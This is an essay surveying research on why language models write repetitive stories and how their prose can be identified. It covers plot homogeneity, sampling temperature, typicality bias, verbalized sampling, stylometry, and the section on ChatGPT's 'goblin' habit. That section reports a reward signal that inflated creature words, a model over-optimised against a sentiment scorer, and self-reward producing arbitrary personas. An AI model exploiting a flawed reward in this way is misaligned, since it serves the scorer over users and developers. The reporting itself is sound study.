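Counting words can miss repetition, because two stories can share a plot but hardly any vocabulary. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The researchers gave GPT-4 the story without this ending and asked for 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

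Any one of these endings would seem reasonable on its own, and a reader might even like the bakery until it appeared in another story. Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed about whether models are creative because a reader who has seen one story judges it differently from a reader who has seen twenty.

The researchers turned this observation into a score. To score a passage from the middle of a story, a program cuts the story off at each earlier point, has a model write 20 new continuations from there, and counts how many contain the same plot development. If that share is p, the score at that point is −log p. The passage's score is the average over all the cut-off points, with more weight on the early ones, so a development that the model reproduces from only the first lines gets a low score. When the researchers paraphrased ten human-written stories, the score fell by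 only 4 percent on average, so it depends little on wording.

Human stories scored well above those by GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 50 Reddit prompts and 50 summaries of television episodes. The two models also shared plots. Llama's stories scored only 0.6 points higher on the television plots and 1.6 points higher on the Reddit prompts when GPT-4 wrote the continuations used to score them, whereas human writers scored more than 6 points above Llama.

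The method is limited because it compares every story with what a model would have written. A human story can score highly just by being unlike a model's, even if many other people would have written the same story.

Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoid this problem by comparing human writers with one another. For each of 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, they collected pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second writer had little chance to react to the first. Ten models wrote stories from the same prompts. A judge then read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

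People judged 100 of these sets, with two judges per set, and the two agreed 86 percent of the time. When the reference came from one model and the candidates came from a different model and a human, the judges picked the model's story 91 percent of the time. An automated method, which agreed with the human judges in 82 percent of cases, then judged about 53,000 sets. For most of the models, it picked a second story by the same model over the alternative 80 to 90 percent of the time. When the reference was written by a human, it picked a second human story only 30.8 percent of the time.

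That last figure means that a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. Thennal and Hatzel take this as a sign that models converge on a "mean" narrative. A story in the middle of the range would be closer to most human stories than those stories are to each other. The effect was strongest for the leading commercial models. In a separate comparison that kept only the judge's most confident answers, the judge chose the second human story over the model's as the closer match 6.8 percent of the time for those models and 50 percent of the time for small OLMo models, whose stories resembled each other but not human ones.

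This gives the average-prose argument some of the support it lacked earlier, at least for plots. But the prompt could also explain the result. All the stories in a set answer the same prompt, and if models follow it more closely than people do, their stories will tend to fall near the middle of the set. Either way, the pattern doesn't follow from next-token prediction alone. The OLMo version trained only to imitate example answers had the lowest self-similarity of the ten models, at 62.6 percent.

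### Why temperature leaves the lighthouse standing

The obvious way to make the stories more varied is to add randomness by raising the temperature, which people used to call the "creativity parameter". In 2024, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, using Llama 2-Chat 70B and the prompt "Write a story." They generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures between almost zero and 2, and measured how much each differed from the story the model wrote under greedy decoding.

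Stories generated at higher temperatures used different words from those generated at lower temperatures, but covered much the same range of meanings. Thirty-six readers found them slightly more novel and somewhat harder to follow. The model is now outdated, and the researchers restricted sampling to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which limited the effect of raising the temperature.

Thennal and Hatzel repeated the exercise with three versions of OLMo 3 7B, saved after successive stages of post-training. For the version trained only to imitate example answers, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut self-similarity from 99.2 to 76.9 percent. The same change made little difference for the versions saved after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Changing the nucleus-sampling threshold had no consistent effect on any of them. Thennal and Hatzel did not test temperatures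 above 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher temperatures would make the later versions' stories more varied.

Raising the temperature is unlikely to make the stories much more varied. If a model choosing a story's location gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.95 and five other places 0.01 each, a temperature of 1.25 lowers the lighthouse's probability only to 0.88. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.66, but that temperature also applies to every other token in the story, including the many places where only one word makes sense. The sentences therefore start to become incoherent long before the lighthouse becomes rare.

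A premise also has more than one chance to get into a story. If the model could bring in the lighthouse at any of ten points, with a probability of 0.3 each time, it would appear in 97 percent of stories. If noise cut each probability to 0.2, it would still appear in 89 percent. A stray early word such as "village" doesn't keep the lighthouse out, because the story then has a village with a lighthouse near it.

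Most of the randomness in sampling affects the wording rather than the plot. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4 phrased the policeman's directions in many different ways, but half the time the route still included the second left. Seed-conditioning avoids this problem by adding the randomness before the model writes the first word.

Telling a model to be different doesn't reliably fix this either. Thennal and Hatzel had the models in a group take turns, showed each one all the stories written so far, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones. The test may understate the instruction's effect, because the judge only decides which of two stories is closer. The models' stories could have become much more varied and still been judged closer to each other than to human ones.

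Xu and colleagues did better with a brute-force method that built one story a passage at a time, generating 100 candidates for each passage and keeping the one that scored highest for unusual plot. The resulting story was more interesting than GPT-4's ordinary attempt and scored 5.3 points higher, but it took 2,000 times as many calls to the model. On a finer version of the same score, it was still 6.4 points below the human story.

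### Typicality bias

Changing the temperature barely affects the versions of OLMo with preference training, so something in that training may be making their output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training a model to imitate example answers, by contrast, can leave its output either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

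Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters choose between two equally good jokes, and one of them is the kind of joke they have heard before, they may lean towards it. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is. A rater's score then has two parts:

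score = merit + α × log P(answer)

P(answer) is the probability the base model assigns to the whole answer, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters reward only merit.

Reinforcement learning raises the average score, but developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Without typicality bias, the best solution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(merit/β). The bias adds α log P to the score, which contributes a further factor of exp(α log P/β), and that is the same as P to the power α/β. Together they give

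new probability ∝ P(answer)^γ × exp(merit/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1. If α is twice β, γ is 3. If the base model would then write one of two equally good stories twice as often as the other, the odds after training are 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1. Odds of 10 to 1 become 1,000 to 1. A slight bias among the raters is enough to cause this, even if none of them thinks the rarer story is worse.

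Among equally good answers, this is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ. A user cannot simply reverse it by setting the temperature to 3, because that setting applies to one token at a time.

To check that the bias exists, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

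The sign of that result is more convincing than its size or proposed cause. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and a base model may also assign clearer prose a higher probability. In that case, the raters were rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. The estimate also uses the average log probability per token, but the formula needs the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly to calculate γ. HelpSteer's ratings are mostly about helpfulness, and raters might prefer familiar text more or less strongly when they judge fiction.

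### Asking for five stories and their probabilities

If preference training has made a model's most likely whole answers even more likely, a different request might get around the problem. In the paper's example, five separate requests for a coffee joke produced the same one, about coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. A single request for five jokes can't be met with one joke, so the model would have to produce others.

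*Verbalized Sampling* has the model write five answers, each with a probability. The idea is that the most typical reply to such a request is a spread of answers like the one the base model learned, so even a model that always gives the most typical reply will produce variety. The user can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds produced more variety. The method needs no training and no access to the model's settings.

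The researchers tried it on poems, stories and jokes with models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They measured variety as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between a model's answers.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

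The last method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. People who compared pairs of outputs also noticed the difference, though it was modest for stories, where their average rating rose from 2.74 to 3.06 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

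Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list. For jokes, the list accounts for nearly all of it, and asking for probabilities adds only a few points. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on questions with many acceptable answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as just asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92.8 percent of the acceptable answers, and the best version of verbalized sampling covered 87.2 percent. For stories and poems, the evidence that the probabilities matter still comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues.

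Even so, post-training hasn't erased the more varied stories, since a change of prompt can still produce them. The same model writes one joke over and over when asked for a single joke, but several different jokes when asked for several. Its probabilities have collapsed onto a few responses only for particular kinds of request.

### Testing typicality bias on the lighthouse

If typicality bias causes mode collapse, post-training should exaggerate whatever the base model already favoured. The coffee joke may well fit this pattern, but the lighthouse fits badly because the words favoured after post-training weren't typical to begin with.

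OLMo's training data are public, so the frequency of the three names in the data can be compared with their frequency in the stories it writes. Mara is the most common of the three in the pre-training fiction, and Elara is the rarest. In OLMo's own stories, Elara is by far the most common and Mara the rarest. A process that only sharpened the base model's probabilities could not reverse their order.

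The order does match the post-training fiction, where Elara comes first, then Elias, then Mara, but the gaps are wider in OLMo's stories. Elara is about twice as frequent as Elias in the post-training fiction and more than seven times as frequent in OLMo's stories. The ratio of Elara to Mara rises from 5 to 1 to 78 to 1. In both cases, raising the first ratio to a power of about 2.7 or 2.8 gives the second. So something like the formula could apply if it starts from a model that has already learned from the post-training stories, instead of from the base model.

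Three names are very little evidence, and the occupations don't fit the pattern. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the post-training fiction, yet OLMo writes "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor". Sharpening alone should also have favoured whatever is most common in the data, which is unlikely to be a lighthouse when so much of the data is fan fiction.

The other half of the formula can make a rare kind of story the most common. Suppose that 3 percent of a model's stories are gentle lighthouse stories, that they score half a point higher than the rest, and that β is 0.1. Training multiplies their odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which raises their share to 82 percent. If reward models gave lower scores to stories with copyrighted characters or adult content, as Hamilton and Mimno's guess implies, the remaining stories could gain this kind of advantage, and typicality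 bias could then make the most common of them even more common. These numbers are invented, and Hamilton and Mimno did not measure the scores that lighthouse stories receive.

Neither comparison of stories includes a base model, and the frequency of a word in the training text is only a rough guide to what a base model would write after "Write a story". Thennal and Hatzel left out OLMo's base model because it didn't write coherent stories and kept missing the word limit. Testing a larger base model with a page that looks like the start of a story collection might show whether models already tended to write about lighthouses before post-training.

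### A habit that four companies' models share

Post-training has moved the models' probabilities so far from the text people wrote that what is common in that text no longer predicts what a model will write. If a model returned the most common patterns in its data, OLMo would write fan fiction, and no model would write about Elias. This is evidence against some versions of the view that machine writing is only statistics.

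The lighthouse stories give little support to the rival view either. More than half of Claude's stories have the same title, which could look like a personal taste for lighthouses, except that Gemini and GPT write about them too. It is reasonable to suspect copying rather than a shared taste, because models train on each other's output.

The names do distinguish one model from another. Gemini used "Elias" more than a thousand times as often as Claude did. Across 5,000 stories, that difference isn't due to chance, so it is at least a regularity specific to one model. But the five requests were almost the same sentence, so the study gives little evidence about whether the habit would persist in other contexts. OLMo's frequent use of "Elara" has a plausible source in its post-training data. The other companies' data are private, so nobody outside can check whether "Elias" and "Mara" have a similar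 origin. The counts also don't show which name a model would pick if a prompt offered it both.

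## How a rewarded personality filled ChatGPT's answers with goblins

In late 2025 and early 2026, ChatGPT increasingly compared things to goblins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic". As with the lighthouse stories, nobody had asked for these comparisons. But here the developer could search training records that outsiders never see, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for one optional personality.

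### From GPT-5.1 to the "Nerdy" setting

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

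By March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining that the word "goblin" turned up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI then looked at which conversations contained it. Users could pick a personality for ChatGPT, which added hidden instructions to the conversation. For the "Nerdy" personality, the instructions were to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

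Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7
All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.34

so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere.

OpenAI argues that if the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the word would have spread more evenly. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture supplied the vocabulary. Nerdy's instructions also encourage whimsy, so some of the gap would exist without any special training, but they don't easily explain the growth. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881 percent, or roughly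 fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that personality training was amplifying the habit.

### The audit of the reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, whereas an unbiased signal would do so in about half.

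That percentage counts datasets, so it measures how consistent the leaning was, not how strong. Even a weak leaning could have been enough to make "goblin" common, because the more often the model writes the word, the more often training can reward it. To take invented numbers, suppose the word appears in one of every 1,000 playful answers and each round of training raises its odds by 10 percent. After 50 rounds, the odds are 117 times higher and the word appears in about one answer in ten.

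The audit does not show whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, and that may have raised their scores. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in a single answer and scoring it again, but it reports no such test. The distinction hardly matters for how the habit spread, because a high score also makes words that did not contribute to it more likely.

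OpenAI also doesn't explain why creature words counted as playful. An older accident at the company suggests how it could happen. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Paul Christiano's team there trained a GPT model too hard against a program that scored text for positive sentiment, and the model ended up writing about wedding parties however the story began. The scorer probably measured sentiment poorly and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. A scorer for nerdy playfulness might likewise rate goblins with unusually high confidence. The association has some basis in what programmers have written. One commenter on the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quoted an early Unix manual, in which "a gnome deep in the system is gathering your characters".

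If that guess is right, human text partly explains the goblins. The model learned from it that small creatures go with a certain kind of joke, and a reward can only strengthen what a model already writes now and then. But human text can't explain why the model's use of "goblin" rose fortyfold between two versions of GPT, because the word's frequency on the internet did not rise fortyfold in that time.

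All the evidence about the reward comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can check it. But Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, found the habit itself in its own traffic.

### How the habit left the personality

OpenAI gave the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. The company found that the words became more frequent during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 100 per 10,000 answers with the instructions, they might rise from 1 to 10 without them. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can easily affect the other.

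Reusing a model's output as training data gives the habit another way to spread. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn the reward contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model writes that word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for a model to imitate.
5. The model that imitates them writes the word still more readily.

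The fourth step can spread the word "goblin" beyond the Nerdy personality, because the training examples may not include the Nerdy instructions. Next-token prediction is also part of the explanation again at this step, since a model that writes "goblin" after imitating such examples is partly just predicting its training text correctly, although an earlier model wrote that text under the influence of a reward.

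The habit spread to GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate. It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't make clear how much of the reward GPT-5.5 had received before the discovery, so how much of the habit came from the examples is unknown.

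Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 737 percent under the "Quirky" personality and 265 percent under "Friendly", but fell under "Efficient" and "Professional", according to PC Gamer. These figures fit a habit tied to informal, jokey writing. They fit less well with OpenAI's finding that goblin mentions grew nearly equally with and without the Nerdy instructions, but that finding is based on samples from training, while the personality figures compare released models.

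*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a habit spreads. The researchers trained small open models to imitate answers that all mentioned a goblin. They trained each model with one fixed system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, and then counted its mentions of goblins under other system prompts. One of the training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions.

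Models trained with a persona prompt of this kind rarely mentioned goblins under other prompts. Across three such prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8 percent of answers under the prompt used in training and in 0.4 percent under the others. Persona training had a larger effect under other prompts when the models had first had goblin training with no system prompt. That first round alone put goblins into 46.4 percent of answers under the other prompts, and the persona training then raised the figure by more than 20 points, to 68.0 percent.

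These models are small and learned from examples instead of a reward, so they are only loosely comparable to ChatGPT. Still, the comparison suggests that the Nerdy training might have done little harm outside its own setting if goblins had not also entered the general training data. Zhao and colleagues also found a way to reduce the spread. When they trained a model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 39.4 percent of its answers under other prompts. Adding a penalty for changing how the model answers without a system prompt cut that figure to 4.5 percent, without reducing goblins where the researchers wanted them.

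### Outside tests and later models

The public learned of the problem from the instructions OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in Codex. They include the words "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and also ban other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to a report carried by Slashdot, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words and is absent from the instructions for earlier models in the same file.

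For a day or so, outsiders could only guess at the cause. Scott Alexander thought that a couple of human raters must have liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their approval. Amanda Askell of Anthropic hoped that the raters "just love goblins". OpenAI also attributed the goblins to a reward, but didn't mention any raters who liked goblins. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI described only a "reward signal".

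*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* was written during this period. Its author spent about an hour trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins in answers to short questions, and mostly failed. The table shows how many answers out of ten mentioned a goblin when the model had no system prompt.

| Question | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a creature that starts with G | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
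| Favourite word that starts with g and ends with n | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| What would you want to discuss about fantasy and adventure? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The author took this as evidence against reinforcement learning from human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes trigger the goblins. The test was too small to show much. If a model mentioned goblins in 2 percent of its answers, ten answers would include none about 82 percent of the time. A bigger problem is that the goblins appeared in metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for one. A commenter who had told ChatGPT to use a wry sense of humour reported goblins "every other turn" from GPT-5.5.

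No published count of goblin mentions seems to cover any model after GPT-5.5, and Sam Altman was joking when he promised "extra goblins" in GPT-6. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI describes that model as more concise and direct than earlier ones. A terser style leaves less room for whimsical comparisons, but without a count we can't tell whether goblins became less common.

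Newer models have their own habits. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who likes to have models draw a pelican riding a bicycle, noticed in September that GPT-6 Astra tends to give the pelican a red neckerchief. Nobody has published an explanation.

### Whether a known cause rules out a preference

After OpenAI's report, there is a good case that ChatGPT never liked goblins, and that a badly aimed reward merely made the word more probable. The word didn't help the person asking about ovens, and if the scorer had given higher scores to answers that mentioned walruses, ChatGPT would presumably have filled its answers with walruses just as whimsically. Before the report, a reader might have taken the goblins for a sense of humour.

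But human tastes have causes too, and many are just as accidental. Someone may love aniseed because a grandparent kept aniseed sweets in a coat pocket, and learning this doesn't show that they never liked it. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT's goblin problem* quotes IBM's explanation of reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns "to prefer actions for which it was rewarded". This is the field's usual vocabulary and settles nothing about ChatGPT, but it uses "prefer" for a tendency with a known origin.

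The neckerchief makes it hard to argue that a tendency stops being a preference once its cause is known. If OpenAI found a reward behind it tomorrow, GPT-6 Astra would go on drawing the same pelicans. Withdrawing the word "preference" at that point would reflect a change in what people know about the model, not in what it does. And since every tendency of a trained model comes from its training somehow, a rule that excluded tendencies with known causes would eventually leave no preferences at all.

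An accidental reward can also affect much more than a verbal habit. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small model 60 times on scores that it gave its own answers, with the same questions in the same order. The resulting models differed widely. One identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China, and others professed a love of the universe or loyalty to the Party. Zhong calls this a toy project, but found the models largely self-consistent, even though their personas had origins at least as arbitrary as the goblins'.

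A better reason to doubt that ChatGPT had a stable preference for goblins is that the tendency was narrow. Goblins turned up across many subjects, but when *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked GPT-5.5 for its favourite word, the model answered "garden" nine times out of ten. It also called goblins "bad" in all ten answers, then "good" in all ten once it had the Codex instructions, which forbid mentioning them. Ten tries per question is thin evidence, but the answers suggest a verbal habit more than a liking for goblins.

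## Recognising models by their prose, and training them to write like one author

Verbal habits can identify human writers too. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays, now called the Federalist Papers, to persuade New York to ratify the American constitution. Lists later attributed to Hamilton and to Madison differed on which of the two had written twelve of the essays. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963) investigated the question by counting words. Identifying a writer by such measurable habits is called stylometry.

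### Hamilton's "upon"

Small filler words are better than words like "war" for telling Hamilton's writing from Madison's, because how often a writer uses them depends much less on the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, whatever he was writing about, while Madison used it about once in six thousand. Sentence length didn't help, because Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

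Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words doesn't contain the word "upon". An essay of that length would contain it about 6 times on average at Hamilton's rate, and about 0.33 times at Madison's. If the word turns up at random at those rates, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, for Hamilton, and e^(−1/3), or 0.72, for Madison. The word's absence is therefore about 290 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay as if Hamilton did.

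Mosteller and Wallace combined 30 words by multiplying their ratios together in this way. They also allowed for drift in a writer's rates from one essay to the next, which makes the odds less extreme. With that allowance, the method identified the right author for all 98 papers whose author they knew, although the rates came from those same papers. It attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison, with odds of more than 200 to 1 even in the weakest case. A handful of very common words, including "to", "of" and "by", contributed more to the result than "upon" did.

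Hamilton's prose was regular enough for a statistician to recognise, partly by how often he wrote "upon". This regularity doesn't show that he liked the word, since he probably never noticed how often he used it, or that he didn't choose his arguments. Regularity in a model's prose can't settle the dispute about machine writing either, because it would be there whether or not the model were making choices.

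### Next-token prediction as a test of authorship

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch using only next-token prediction, each on about 643,000 tokens by one of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They then measured each model's next-token prediction loss on books it had not seen.

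In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the model trained on the same author had the lowest loss on every unseen book. The method also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally published under L. Frank Baum's name, to his successor Ruth Plumly Thompson, as scholars now do.

Some of this could be due to subject matter, since a model trained on *Oz* books will give a higher probability to words like "wizard". To find out how much, the researchers masked parts of the text and retrained the models. The models reliably recognised five of the eight authors from the filler words alone and six from the other words alone, but only three from grammatical categories.

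The models were tiny, and the experiment tested how well they predicted text, not how well they wrote. But it does show that a model has to learn what is peculiar to Austen's writing to predict it with low loss.

### Naming the model behind an answer

Commercial models can be told apart by their prose, even though they train on largely overlapping text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on new ones. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

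They then altered the answers to see which part of the text distinguished the models, training a new classifier for each alteration. They did the same with four base models, where random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Version of the text | Chat models: correct (%) | Base models: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 87.3 |
| Words shuffled into random order | 88.9 | 68.3 |
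| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 74.0 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 44.7 |

The shuffled-word result means that word frequencies alone identify a chat model most of the time, much as they identified Madison. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. But translation into Chinese removes English filler words, so the models must also differ in what they say and how they arrange it. Layout is part of the difference, since a classifier given only the headings, lists and bold type, with the words blanked out, still scored 73.1 percent on the chat models.

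A classifier could usually tell the base models apart too, so at least some of a model's recognisable style comes from next-token prediction on its particular training text. Post-training seems to make models more recognisable. The classifier identified the post-trained versions of the same four models more easily, with 96.3 percent accuracy, although the comparison is rough because the base models continued web pages instead of answering questions.

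The sampling method contributes very little to a model's recognisable style. Sun and colleagues had one model answer under different sampling methods and trained a classifier to identify which method had produced each answer. Its accuracy never exceeded 59.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The style evidently lies in the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

A model can also pick up its style from another model. The researchers trained base versions of Llama and Gemma to imitate the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5 percent of the time before this training and 59.8 percent afterwards, not much better than chance. The researchers also trained one copy of a base model on answers by Llama and another copy of the same base model on answers by Gemma. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9 percent of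 the time. In these experiments, a model's style depended much more on the text it had imitated than on which network was trained.

### What happens in the stories

All of this is about answers to ordinary requests, and mostly about their wording. A novelist also chooses what happens, in what order, and how much to explain. In *StoryScope*, a study from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) asked whether those choices distinguish models from people, and models from one another, when style is left out.

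The researchers had a model work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories by human authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt. After a few refusals, there were 51,336 machine stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

To decide what to measure, the researchers had GPT-5.1 reduce 600 of the stories to outlines, compare the outlines of stories written from the same prompt, and propose questions that would bring out the differences. After they merged duplicates, 304 questions remained, such as how often the narrative jumps in time, or whether the protagonist's own choices resolve the plot. Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them for every story. The researchers checked 240 of its answers against those of human readers and found close agreement.

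They then removed 47 questions that touched on style and trained a classifier on the remaining 257. It separated human from machine stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2 percent. Macro-F1 counts both missed stories and false alarms, and gives the human stories as much weight as the far more numerous machine ones. The classifier scored 68.4 percent at identifying which of the six sources had written a story, where guessing would give 16.7. Adding the style questions back raised the two scores to 96.0 and 77.3 percent.

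Classifiers that used the raw text scored above 99 percent on both tasks, so word counts work better than narrative features for detecting machine prose. The narrative features are still useful because they show which storytelling decisions differ.

| Feature of the story | Human stories (%) | Machine stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52 | 77 |
| There are no subplots | 57 | 79 |
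| Emotion comes through bodily sensation | 38 | 81 |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59 | 38 |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 47 | 24 |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 28 | 7 |

Two of these support critics' complaints, based on much smaller samples, that models spell out their themes and describe feelings as physical sensations. Human stories also jump around in time more and end ambiguously more often.

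The models differ from one another in smaller ways. Events escalate less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source, and Claude's stories often have epilogues but rarely dream sequences. GPT uses gossip or rumour to move the plot in 64 percent of its stories, compared with 44 to 55 percent for the other sources. Gemini's settings are bleak and oppressive 88 percent of the time, though its endings are the tidiest. DeepSeek tends to reveal important background early. Kimi has few distinctive habits, and the classifier often confused it with Gemini and DeepSeek.

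These habits are harder to remove than favourite words. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to get rid of clichés, purple prose and similar faults, but the classifier's score on those stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Editors had already chosen the human stories for publication, whereas each machine story was a first attempt. The prompts may also have biased the result. If a model reduces a story full of flashbacks to a premise, it may well leave the flashbacks out, and nothing in particular would then lead the models writing from that premise to restore them. The questions came from a search for differences between these six sources, so they aren't a neutral list of what matters in fiction.

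These objections apply less to the differences between the models, because all five wrote from the same prompts. The differences are also better evidence of a stable tendency than the lighthouses, which came from five nearly identical requests. GPT's gossip appears in stories written from thousands of different premises, which makes it closer to a preference by the behavioural definition, though a mild one.

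### How models can be alike and still be told apart

*Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) found that stories by one model resemble each other more than stories by people do. It compared them using Burrows' Delta, a standard measure in literary studies. For each of the most common words in a collection, here the top 100, the method calculates how far each story's use of the word is from the collection's average, relative to how much use of that word usually varies. The Delta between two stories is the average difference between their figures for these words, so a low value means a similar style.

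He used 250 stories by people recruited online and 130 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Each story continued one of two prompts about someone falling in love with an artificial human. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, and GPT-4's was tighter than GPT-3.5's. The human stories were widely scattered, and a few of GPT-3.5's fell among them.

The models are old and the stories ran to only a few hundred words. A bigger problem is that the 250 human stories came from many different people, while each machine cluster came from a single model. If one of those people had written 50 stories on the same theme, those stories would probably have clustered too, as Hamilton's essays do. Part of the apparent mechanical uniformity therefore comes from having one writer produce a lot of text. Comparing a model with a group of people doesn't show whether it is more uniform than a single person.

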